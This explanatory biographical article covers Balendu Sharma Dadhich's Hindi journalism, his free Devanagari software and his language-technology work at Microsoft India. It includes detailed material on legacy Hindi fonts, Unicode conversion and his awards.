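# Balendu Sharma Dadhich: Hindi journalism, Hindi software and language technology at Microsoft India

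## Writing Hindi on a computer, and the software Dadhich made for it

Balendu Sharma Dadhich (बालेन्दु शर्मा दाधीच) is an Indian journalist and technologist who works on the use of Hindi and other Indian languages on computers. He wrote and edited in Hindi, including at the news site Prabhasakshi, received awards for his work, released free Hindi software, and became a director at Microsoft in India. *Technology to enable Indian languages*, an undated India Education Diary report of a talk he gave, lists his title as Director (Indian Languages and Accessibility), where accessibility means making technology usable by people with disabilities. In 2015 he wrote an article, "हिंदी की विशुद्ध खुशबू" ("The pure fragrance of Hindi"), for the information technology section of *गगनांचल*, a Hindi journal of the Indian Council for Cultural Relations whose July–October issue that year marked the tenth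 World Hindi Conference in Bhopal.

Dadhich's software addressed a problem that people who type in English rarely face. For years, a computer could display and print Hindi even though the file contained no Hindi characters.

### Legacy fonts and typewriter keys

A computer stores text as numbers. ASCII, the early standard, has 128 codes, which cover the English letters, digits and punctuation but leave no room for Devanagari, the script of Hindi, Marathi, Nepali and Sanskrit. Indian font makers worked around this by drawing Devanagari shapes in the places of Latin letters. In Kruti Dev, one of the most common of these legacy fonts, the code for the Latin letter g appears on the screen as ह (ha) and the code for n as द (da). The file still contains g and n, so anyone who opens it without the font sees a jumble of Latin letters and punctuation marks.

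Font makers did not agree on which code stood for which shape. Sanskrit Documents, a website that collects Sanskrit texts, counted about 20 Devanagari encodings, "one font - one encoding". It objected that nobody could search such text, that converting it from one encoding to another was difficult, and that a document could hold Devanagari and Roman letters but not, for example, Cyrillic. In *Unicodify*, the linguist Andrew Hardie describes the same problem across South Asian scripts, with much existing text in "one of many incompatible 8-bit encodings". India had an official 8-bit code, ISCII, but many web pages used fonts that did not follow it, and Hardie built his conversion programs mainly for those pages.

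The loss of search is easy to underrate because the printed page looks perfect. Sharma and Dhyani, who worked at the Central Road Research Institute in New Delhi, argue in *Scientific and Technical Writing in Hindi* that technical writing in Hindi can bring scientific knowledge to the general public. In the electronic copy of their Hindi text, the words for "technical writing in Hindi" are "fgUnh esa rduhdh ys[ku". The right font displays this as हिन्दी में तकनीकी लेखन, but a search for हिन्दी will not find it.

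Kruti Dev's odd choice of letters comes from the Remington layout, the Hindi typewriter layout carried over to computer keyboards. A trained typist could therefore pick the font from a menu and type as before, with no other software. A typewriter prints shapes from left to right, in the order the typist strikes the keys.

The Indian government's standard layout, InScript, follows the order of sounds instead. It puts vowels under the left hand and consonants under the right, and each sound has the same key in every Indian script it covers. Typing हिन्दी on an English keyboard takes the keys u, f, v, d, o and r in InScript, and f, g, Shift-u, n and h in the Remington layout. Hardly any of the skill carries over from one layout to the other, so Hindi programs had good reason to offer more than one.

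### What Unicode changed

Unicode is the international standard that gives every character of every script its own number, so text reads the same on any device. The number for ह is U+0939 in every Unicode font, and the font affects only how the letter looks. A file can therefore mix Hindi with English or Russian, and a search engine can match Hindi words.

Ordinary office workers took a long time to learn the difference between a character's number and its shape. At a seminar on Hindi for Indian government departments in Shillong in December 2017, Singh (2017) opened *यूनिकोड तथा हिन्दी शब्द संसाधन* ("Unicode and Hindi word processing") by asking whether Unicode was a font, a typing tool or a way of typing Hindi. He answered that it is a technology that assigns a unique code to each letter. The confusion is understandable, because a typist who had used Kruti Dev for years got both the layout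 and the letters by choosing a font, and had no reason to think of them as separate.

In his talk at the Indian Institute of Mass Communication, reported by India Education Diary, Dadhich said that Unicode had enabled 154 languages to work on phones and computers. Without it, he said, people could neither read news websites nor send messages in their own language. The figure is probably a count of scripts, since version 13 of Unicode, released in March 2020, covered 154 of them. A single script can serve many languages, as Devanagari does. The claim about news websites is also a little too strong, since some Hindi sites used legacy fonts, although readers needed the right font and search engines could not interpret the text.

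Unicode included Devanagari from its first version in 1991, but the standard alone did not put Hindi on people's computers. According to a Business Standard report, apparently from February 1998, V. P. Bhatkar, the head of the government computing centre C-DAC, was still calling for web standards, browsers and e-mail for Indian languages. By then, a government laboratory in Mumbai was already developing software to translate English news stories into Hindi for agencies and newspapers, with a desk editor simplifying complicated sentences first.

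Windows XP, released in 2001, supported Hindi in Unicode, but this support was not always switched on. If it was off, the user had to open the regional settings, tick a box to install files for "complex scripts", supply the Windows CD and restart the computer. A second box, several menus down, extended the support to all programs. Someone who only wanted to write a letter could do it faster with a legacy font.

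The use of Hindi online grew quickly after that. In his editorial for the 2015 issue of *गगनांचल*, Ashok Chakradhar wrote that the number of Hindi blogs had risen from only about 700 in 2007 to nearly 100,000. He also remarked on how easily people could type Hindi on social media. This growth required Unicode, but internet access in India was spreading in the same years, so we can't tell from the two numbers how much of the growth Unicode caused.

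### Converting हिन्दी to Unicode

A great deal of text from before Unicode was typed in legacy fonts, and font converters turn it into Unicode text. This seems to require only swapping letters using a table, and for the word हिन्दी the table is short.

| Character in the file | Shape the font draws | Unicode code points |
|---|---|---|
| f | ि (short i) | U+093F |
| g | ह (ha) | U+0939 |
| U | न् (half na) | U+0928, U+094D |
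| n | द (da) | U+0926 |
| h | ी (long i) | U+0940 |

The capital U needs two code points, one for the n and one for the virama, U+094D. A Devanagari consonant includes the vowel "a" unless another sign changes it, and the virama removes that vowel so that the n joins the d after it. The five characters of "fgUnh" become six code points. Hardie's Unicodify writes its output in UTF-16, a form of Unicode in which each of the six takes two bytes, so the word grows from 5 bytes to 12.

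Replacing the characters in order gives the wrong sequence, U+093F, U+0939, U+0928, U+094D, U+0926, U+0940. The short i sign is written to the left of its consonant but pronounced after it ("hi", not "ih"). Typists using a typewriter type the sign first, and the legacy file keeps that order. Unicode stores the sign after the consonant, as it is pronounced, and the software that draws the text moves it to the left. The correct sequence is therefore U+0939, U+093F, U+0928, U+094D, U+0926, U+0940. If a converter doesn't reorder the characters, most programs display the stray vowel sign on a dotted circle, and a search for हिन्दी still fails.

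Moving the sign one place to the right works for हिन्दी but not for every Hindi word. The first few pages of *सूचना प्रौद्योगिकी* (2015), a school textbook on information technology from India's Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), are mostly in a legacy font and contain several harder cases. Delhi, दिल्ली, appears there as "fnYyh", which confirms the values of f, n and h in the table. The word for a booklet, पुस्तिका, appears as "iqfLrdk". Here the f comes before a joined pair of consonants, स्त, and the converter has to move the short i past both, because stopping after the first would split the pair.

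The board's name adds two more problems. "Education", शिक्षा, is "f'k{kk" in the file. The first two k's each supply the vertical stroke that completes a consonant, and the third is the long vowel ā. A converter therefore has to replace the longer combinations first, turning 'k into श and {k into क्ष, and then treat any remaining k as a vowel. The word "board", बोर्ड, is "cksMZ". The final Z is an r that appears as a small hook above the last letter but is pronounced before it, so the converter has to move it to the left.

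A converter also has to distinguish the text that needs converting from the text that doesn't. The same textbook includes a line in ordinary English about its paper stock, and a converter that processed everything would turn the word "used" into नेमक, which means nothing. Punctuation can cause errors too, because the legacy font displays an ampersand as a hyphen. On the title page, the word स्तर ("level") is in Unicode, but the "-2" after it is stored as "&2" in the old encoding. In a word-processor file, the converter can check which font applies to each stretch of text, but plain text has no font information, so a person has to mark the passages by hand.

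*स्मारिका* (2024), a Hindi Day souvenir volume from the Department of Official Language, the government department that promotes Hindi, still has whole passages in a legacy font. In them the word for Hindi is stored as "fganh", because the volume uses the other accepted spelling, हिंदी, with a dot for the nasal sound. The two spellings also differ in Unicode, where U+0902 replaces the n and the virama, so a simple search for one misses the other even after a perfect conversion. In May 2026 the Google Workspace Marketplace still listed *Unicode Converter*, an add-on unconnected with Dadhich that converts Kruti Dev and a similar font, DevLys, inside Google Docs and Sheets. It can convert a whole document or only selected text.

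Dadhich's own 2015 article has a related problem. In text extracted from the journal's PDF, its title appears as "हहंदी की हवशुद्ध खुशबू". Each short i has become the letter ह, and in the second damaged word that letter clearly comes before the consonant, where a typewriter would have put the short i. The file is still hard to search, even though the characters are Unicode this time.

### Madhyam

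The best-documented of Dadhich's programs is Madhyam (माध्यम, "medium"), a free word processor for Devanagari. The description here comes from a surviving copy of an old Wikipedia article. Madhyam offered two keyboard layouts, which mattered to typists for the reasons above. The version described in the article did not support Unicode. It also could not mix text styles and sizes within a document, which made it closer to a notepad than to Microsoft Word.

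The lack of Unicode was the more serious limit. Text from that version of Madhyam would have had the same drawbacks as other pre-Unicode Hindi text. Recipients needed a suitable font to read it, and anyone who wanted to put it on a modern website would first have had to convert it. This made little difference for a letter or notice that was going to be printed.

Free software of this kind had some value when even modest programs cost money. The Indian computer magazine PCQuest reviewed one such paid program in *Multilingual Notepad*. Made by a company in Mumbai, it cost 695 rupees and handled English, Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. It matched Indian letters to English keys by sound, which suited people who had never learned to use a Hindi typewriter, and it had an on-screen keyboard to help them. The magazine called it economical, though it had no spell-checker. Because Gujarati has its own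 script, the paid program supported a script that a Devanagari word processor did not.

The review and the first release of Madhyam are both undated, so the two programs may not have been available at the same time. Madhyam was free, which made it easier to try, but the number of people who used it is also unknown.

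## Journalism, Prabhasakshi, books and honors

Dadhich was a journalist as well as a programmer. In late 2014 an article on the Hindi web portal Webdunia, *Chakradhar, Dadhich awarded by Janbhasha Samman*, described him as "a journalist and a technocrat", which in Indian usage means a technical expert. By 2022 technology had become his main profession, though he still wrote for the press. The English-language weekly Organiser, announcing its media awards that year, called him a "former editor" and "a technology and marketing person by profession". Neither article names the newspapers he worked for or the posts he held, so the order of his early jobs is unclear.

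### Prabhasakshi

Dadhich worked at Prabhasakshi (प्रभासाक्षी), a free Hindi news site whose name means roughly "witness of the breaking dawn". It launched in New Delhi on 26 October 2001. Gautam R. Morarka, who also heads the sugar company Dwarikesh Sugar Industries, founded the site and became its chief editor. Dwarikesh Informatics Limited owns the site.

Prabhasakshi covers Indian and world news, elections, sport, health and entertainment, and by its own count publishes about 150 articles a day. Much of this comes from contract writers, freelancers and occasional contributors outside the newsroom. They have included Arun Jaitley and Tarun Vijay, both politicians of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and Sanjay Dwivedi, a former head of the Indian Institute of Mass Communication, where Dadhich gave his talk on Unicode. The site funds itself by selling advertising to private companies and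 government bodies. The news apps DailyHunt and JioNews also carry its stories.

Prabhasakshi launched one day after Windows XP went on sale, when many readers' computers could not yet display Hindi in Unicode. It is unclear whether the site began with Unicode or a legacy font, or whether Dadhich had joined by then.

His exact title, dates and duties there are also uncertain. Morarka's position as chief editor doesn't show who ran the newsroom day to day, because a chief editor who is also the founder may leave that work to someone else.

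### Articles and books

In 2022, Organiser credited Dadhich with more than 1,500 articles on science and technology, equal to one a week for almost 29 years. That is plausible for a regular columnist, but the round number is probably an estimate, and award notices often rely on a biography that the winner supplies.

He wrote in Hindi and English for what Organiser calls "mainstream media", so his usual readers were the general public, not programmers. His 2015 article in *गगनांचल* had a narrower audience.

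Some of Dadhich's journalism, like his software, seems to have been meant to promote Indian-language technology. Organiser lists newspaper articles among the ways he promoted it, along with training, workshops, conferences and marketing campaigns. This would make him partly an advocate for the technology he wrote about, as is common among technology columnists. His programs were free, so he was not using the articles to sell them.

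The same notice credits him with six books but gives no titles, publishers or years. Organiser wrote that he had "authored more than 1500 articles on science and technology, along with six books", which doesn't make clear whether the books are also about technology.

### The Janbhasha Samman

Dadhich received the Dr. Shankar Dayal Singh Janbhasha Samman ("people's language honor") for 2014. The award commemorates Singh, who served in both houses of India's parliament and wrote more than thirty books. It goes to a person or organization that has contributed significantly to the spread and development of Hindi, including its dialects. According to Webdunia, the winner receives a citation and 100,000 rupees.

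V. K. Singh, a retired general who was then the minister of state for statistics, presented it at the National Museum in New Delhi. Webdunia's report has no date, but the ceremony was almost certainly in the last two months of 2014. Singh took over the statistics ministry that November, and the report says that another winner, who received the Padma Shri (a national honor) in 2014, had received it "this year".

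The other winner was Ashok Chakradhar, a satirical poet who received the Janbhasha Samman for 2013 at the same event. He also wrote the 2015 *गगनांचल* editorial on Hindi blogs. Chakradhar was popular at public poetry readings and had written for television and film. The organizers gave the next year's award to someone known for software, which suggests that they took a broad view of what helps a language.

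Webdunia gave two reasons for choosing Dadhich: his work in "free and open source software for Hindi and Indian languages" and his research and ideas on Unicode. It mentioned his journalism when describing him, but not as a reason for the choice.

Calling software "open source" is a stronger claim than calling it "free", because it means that anyone may use, change and pass on the source code. A program can be free of charge even if its code is private. Organiser also mentions his Indian-language software, but describes it only as free for ordinary users. Webdunia names no programs, so its description doesn't establish that Madhyam, his free word processor, was open source.

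### The Atmaram Award

The Atmaram Award, named after the Indian chemist Atma Ram, is one of the Hindi Sevi Samman awards, which the Central Hindi Institute in Agra founded in 1989 to honor service to Hindi. Organiser describes the Atmaram Award as "given by the President of India". The President presents it at the ceremony, but it is the institute's award.

Top Rankers' *President presented Hindi Sevi Samman Awards*, a current-affairs page for exam candidates, lists Dadhich and Dinesh Mani as the winners of the Atmaram Award for 2013. President Pranab Mukherjee presented the awards for 2012, 2013 and 2014 together on 19 April 2016. Dadhich therefore received his Janbhasha Samman for 2014 more than a year before his Atmaram Award for 2013.

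The president's office, Rashtrapati Bhavan, confirmed the date of the ceremony and the three award years in *President of India Presents Hindi Sevi Samman Awards* (2016), but did not name the winners. Smriti Irani, the minister responsible for education, also attended. The day before, the office had announced in *President of India to Present Hindi Sevi Samman Tomorrow* (2016) that each award consisted of 100,000 rupees and a certificate.

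The exam page probably contains a copying error. It lists Devendra Kumar and Shatrughan Prasad as the Atmaram winners for 2012 and also as the 2014 winners of a different award, for journalism and creative literature. Dadhich's name appears only once, so there is no similar reason to doubt his entry, but a list from the institute itself would make the 2013 date more certain.

The awards normally go to 14 people a year in seven categories. Three full years would have produced 42 winners, but *President presents Hindi Sevi Samman Awards* (2016), a news agency report in Business Standard, put the number at 39. The Top Rankers list covers only three of the seven categories, so it cannot explain the difference.

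The Atmaram category covers scientific and technical writing and the development of equipment ("Machinery growth" in Top Rankers' translation). Dadhich could have qualified through his articles, his software or both. The award had gone to someone in language computing before. Om Vikas, a computer scientist who led the Indian government's language technology program, was among its first winners in 1989, along with the astrophysicist Jayant Narlikar.

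### The Organiser and Panchjanya award

In 2022 Dadhich won in the "Science & Technology, Print" category at the first media awards of Organiser and its Hindi counterpart, Panchjanya, weeklies associated with the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organization. Nishi Bhat, a health writer, also won in the category.

The awards had an openly political purpose. Organiser praised the winners for "nation-building" and wrote that they were often fighting the "mighty left ecosystem". Some entries reflect this, such as the one commending Swati Goel Sharma of the magazine *Swarajya* for reporting on religious conversions and cow smuggling. Others do not, such as the entry for Ravish Tiwari, the late national political editor of *The Indian Express*, and the awards for sport and personal finance.

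Dadhich's entry doesn't mention politics. Organiser commended him for using digital technology "for social good" and cited his articles, books, training work, free software and the Atmaram Award. Although the category was for print, much of the work cited was outside journalism.

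## Work at Microsoft India and public views on language technology and AI

The India Education Diary report of Dadhich's talk calls him Microsoft's director for Indian languages and accessibility and places him in New Delhi. It doesn't give the year he joined Microsoft or any earlier title he held there. The report is undated, so it doesn't show whether he still held the post in late 2026.

If the figure of 154 in his talk was a count of scripts, he spoke after March 2020, when Unicode reached that number. The count rose to 159 in September 2021, but he may have given the talk later than that, because speakers often keep using old figures.

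### Languages and accessibility in one post

At a software company, work on languages is mostly localization, which means adapting a program to a language and region, including its menus, typing, dates and sorting. Accessibility covers features such as screen readers, which read the text on a screen aloud to blind people. The two jobs overlap because a blind person who knows only Hindi cannot understand a screen reader that speaks only English. *Breaking barriers in local language computing with Microsoft AI*, an undated Microsoft article from the Windows 10 years, describes Hindi support in Narrator, the company's own screen reader, and suggests that people with visual impairments could use it to read government forms.

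Legacy fonts are also much worse for that person than for a sighted reader. A screen reader works from the characters in the file, so it reads out "fgUnh" as Latin letters, whatever font the computer has. A scanned form contains no characters until software recognizes the letters in the picture. India's 2011 census counted about 5 million people with a disability in seeing.

Organiser credited Dadhich with training and campaigns, which would suit a director who has to persuade schools, offices and newspapers to use existing features. It didn't say how much of this work he did for Microsoft or credit him with designing any of the company's products.

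### Microsoft and Indian languages

Microsoft began Project Bhasha, its program for Indian languages, in 1998 (*bhasha* means "language"). According to an undated article in The Hindu, the company first supported Hindi in 2000, which fits the earlier date if the project took two years to reach customers. Microsoft supported 12 Indian languages by the time of the article. Pradeep Parappil, a product manager for Windows in India, told the newspaper that the company also offered free bilingual and trilingual dictionaries.

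By the time of Windows 10, Hindi speakers could do much more than type, though often in fewer programs than English speakers. Windows had a dictation feature that worked in any text field at the press of two keys, but for Hindi, Microsoft directed people to a separate add-on that worked only in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Another add-on translated whole PowerPoint presentations while keeping their layout, but it supported only three Indian languages: Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. At first, only people who had signed up for test versions of Windows could use handwriting recognition for Devanagari.

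In 2018 Microsoft also began testing phonetic keyboards for Indian languages, which work by sound like the paid notepad that PCQuest reviewed.

Translation was harder because a neural network learns to translate from very large numbers of example sentences, and Indian languages had few of them online. When Microsoft announced neural translation for Indian languages, some time before late 2019, it said the shortage was partly due to old encodings, since much of the existing text didn't follow a standard such as Unicode and was therefore unusable. Krishna Doss Mohan, a senior program manager at Microsoft India, said that six of the world's 20 largest languages are Indian, yet there was "not enough material on the internet" to train the system.

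Font converters written in previous decades now help prepare training data for translation systems, a use that few of the people who wrote them could have had in mind. Engineers training a neural translation system could not use a newspaper's archive in Kruti Dev until someone converted it to Unicode, the same conversion that lets a search engine find हिन्दी.

On 5 October 2023, Microsoft (2023) added Bhojpuri, Bodo, Dogri and Kashmiri to its Translator, bringing the total to 20 Indian languages. It expected the change to affect nearly 61 million people. Most of them speak Bhojpuri, which had about 51 million speakers in the 2011 census. The company called the release a step toward supporting all 22 of India's official languages. Bhojpuri is not one of the 22, so three of them, Manipuri, Sanskrit and Santali, were still missing.

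### The talk at the Indian Institute of Mass Communication

The institute is a government school of journalism, and Dadhich spoke in its "Friday Dialogue" series on new media and the opportunities it offers Indian languages. He was optimistic on the whole. He said that smartphones now came with menus in Indian languages, that more people were using operating systems in these languages, and that the languages were increasingly used in online shopping and government services. He added that technology has good and bad sides, and that people have a responsibility to use it in ways that strengthen Indian languages.

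He called Unicode "the connecting force of Indian languages", which is true in a more literal sense than he may have intended, because Unicode arranges the main Indian scripts in parallel. The Devanagari letter क (ka) is U+0915 and its Bengali counterpart, ক, is U+0995, 128 places later. Most of the other letters the two scripts share are the same distance apart, so a short program can put a Hindi word into Bengali letters by adding 128 to each letter's number. The word is still Hindi, so a Bengali speaker can sound it out but may not know what it means.

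Dadhich also said that Unicode had helped to preserve scripts. Dogri, one of the languages Microsoft added in 2023, has an old script called Dogra. Unicode 11, released in 2018, assigned codes to its letters, so scholars can now type and search historical texts in it. Most people who write Dogri today still use Devanagari, and being able to type Dogra gives them no reason to switch back.

### Endangered languages

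His most ambitious claim was that technology could save many endangered languages. He said that sound processing and optical character recognition (OCR) had made it easier to digitize, preserve and distribute material in a language, and that machine translation had helped bridge the divide between languages.

OCR turns a picture of a page into text. In Devanagari, a horizontal line along the top joins the letters of a word, so the software can't separate them by the gaps between them, as it can in most printed English. Because OCR works from shapes, it can also read a printout in Kruti Dev, whereas the original file would need a converter. The Hindu described a "huge backlog" of undigitized Indian-language material, and OCR is the obvious tool for it. However, OCR can only help with written languages, and many endangered languages have few books or none.

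Sound matters more for languages that have no script. A recording can preserve such a language, but speech recognition software usually has to learn from recordings matched with transcripts, and people have to produce both. In a report on a visit to India by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, NDTV described people in Kharadi, Maharashtra, who record their voices through an organization called Karya to help train Microsoft's AI in Marathi. Marathi had about 83 million speakers in 2011. If a language of that size still lacks recordings, one with a few thousand speakers is far worse off, and it probably has almost no translated text to train a translation system.

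Most of the 20 Indian languages that Microsoft Translator covers are not endangered. The smallest, Bodo, had about 1.5 million speakers in 2011. UNESCO's atlas of endangered languages lists nearly 200 in India.

Even good recordings don't keep a language in use. Boa Sr, the last speaker of Bo, a language of the Andaman Islands, died in 2010. Her words and songs survive in recordings by the linguist Anvita Abbi, but no children were learning the language.

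UNESCO's 2003 guidelines for assessing whether a language is endangered list nine factors, the first of which is whether parents pass the language on to their children. The tools Dadhich described can help most with three of the others, which are documentation, teaching materials and the language's presence in new media. They might also change what speakers think of their own language, since a teenager who can text in it may be less likely to see it as backward. That effect is plausible but indirect, and a family that has decided its children need Hindi or English to find work may not change its mind because of these tools.

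Dadhich's claim holds up best over the long run, as a claim about giving later generations the chance to revive a language. Wampanoag, a Native American language of Massachusetts, had no speakers for more than a century. In the 1990s Jessie Little Doe Baird and others began to revive it from old documents, including a seventeenth-century Bible, and Baird raised a daughter speaking it. They could not have done this without the written record, but the revival also took years of study and teaching.

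The Indian government has since taken up much the same program. In June 2026 India's Press Information Bureau described the use of AI to digitize manuscripts, translate educational material and include tribal and endangered languages, through platforms such as Bhashini and Adi Vaani. One heading was "From cultural preservation to cultural participation", which requires more than digitization.

### His employer's interest

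Microsoft gains when more people use computers in Indian languages, and it has been open about this. In a statement that NDTV quoted, the company said it and its competitors were racing to support more languages because of the "hundreds of millions of potential customers". The title of an August 2014 interview in the marketing magazine IMPACT, *Microsoft Empowers Hindi-Speaking Market Through Technology*, also refers to Hindi speakers as a market.

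The interest can lead to exaggeration. In its Windows 10 article, Microsoft said that more than 422 million native Hindi speakers "struggle to use digital tools" because of language. That is the total number of Hindi speakers in the 2001 census, so it includes infants, people who used computers without difficulty, and people whose main obstacle was not having a computer.

Dadhich, a Microsoft director, told journalism students that more people are using operating systems in Indian languages. Some caution about this claim is reasonable because Microsoft sells an operating system, and India Education Diary gave no figures for it. But the publication didn't report him recommending any Microsoft product, and most of what he praised, including Unicode and OCR, is available from many companies or isn't owned by any company. He had also given away his own Hindi software, so his enthusiasm probably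 wasn't only professional.

The commercial argument is weakest for the languages Dadhich hoped to save. A language with 500 speakers offers almost no customers, compared with tens of millions for Marathi, so somebody other than a product team has to pay for the work. Some of this work happens in research departments. Microsoft's *News & features* page presents an interview with Kalika Bali, a speech and language researcher, about her "outrageous idea" of working with low-resource languages, which have little data for training software. The account of Dadhich's talk does not connect him with her work.

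### Relying on technology

Dadhich also told the students that new media had opened up many possibilities, but warned that people should not rely on technology so much that it hinders their ability to think. Dadhich, who had written more than 1,500 articles, said that readers no longer like long articles and prefer information in small pieces, and that stories of six or seven words had become popular. He saw some good in this, saying that creative work is an art of expression and that the internet was making such arts more prominent.

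The worry about thinking and the remark about reading habits don't depend on each other. People who prefer short items may still think carefully about them, and reading long books may not stop someone from letting software do all their writing. The account of the talk includes no example or study to support the warning, and doesn't make clear whether Dadhich meant AI, social media or the internet in general. Speech recognition, modern OCR and machine translation all use AI, but the account doesn't report his views on whether AI will take jobs, spread misinformation or need regulation.

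Machine translation is a hard case for his warning because he also praised it. People rely on it to read and write in languages they haven't learned. A farmer who uses it to understand a government form in English loses very little, and may have had no other way to read the form. A journalism student who translates every English source by machine has more to lose, because a journalist's job includes judging whether a Hindi sentence means the same as the English one.
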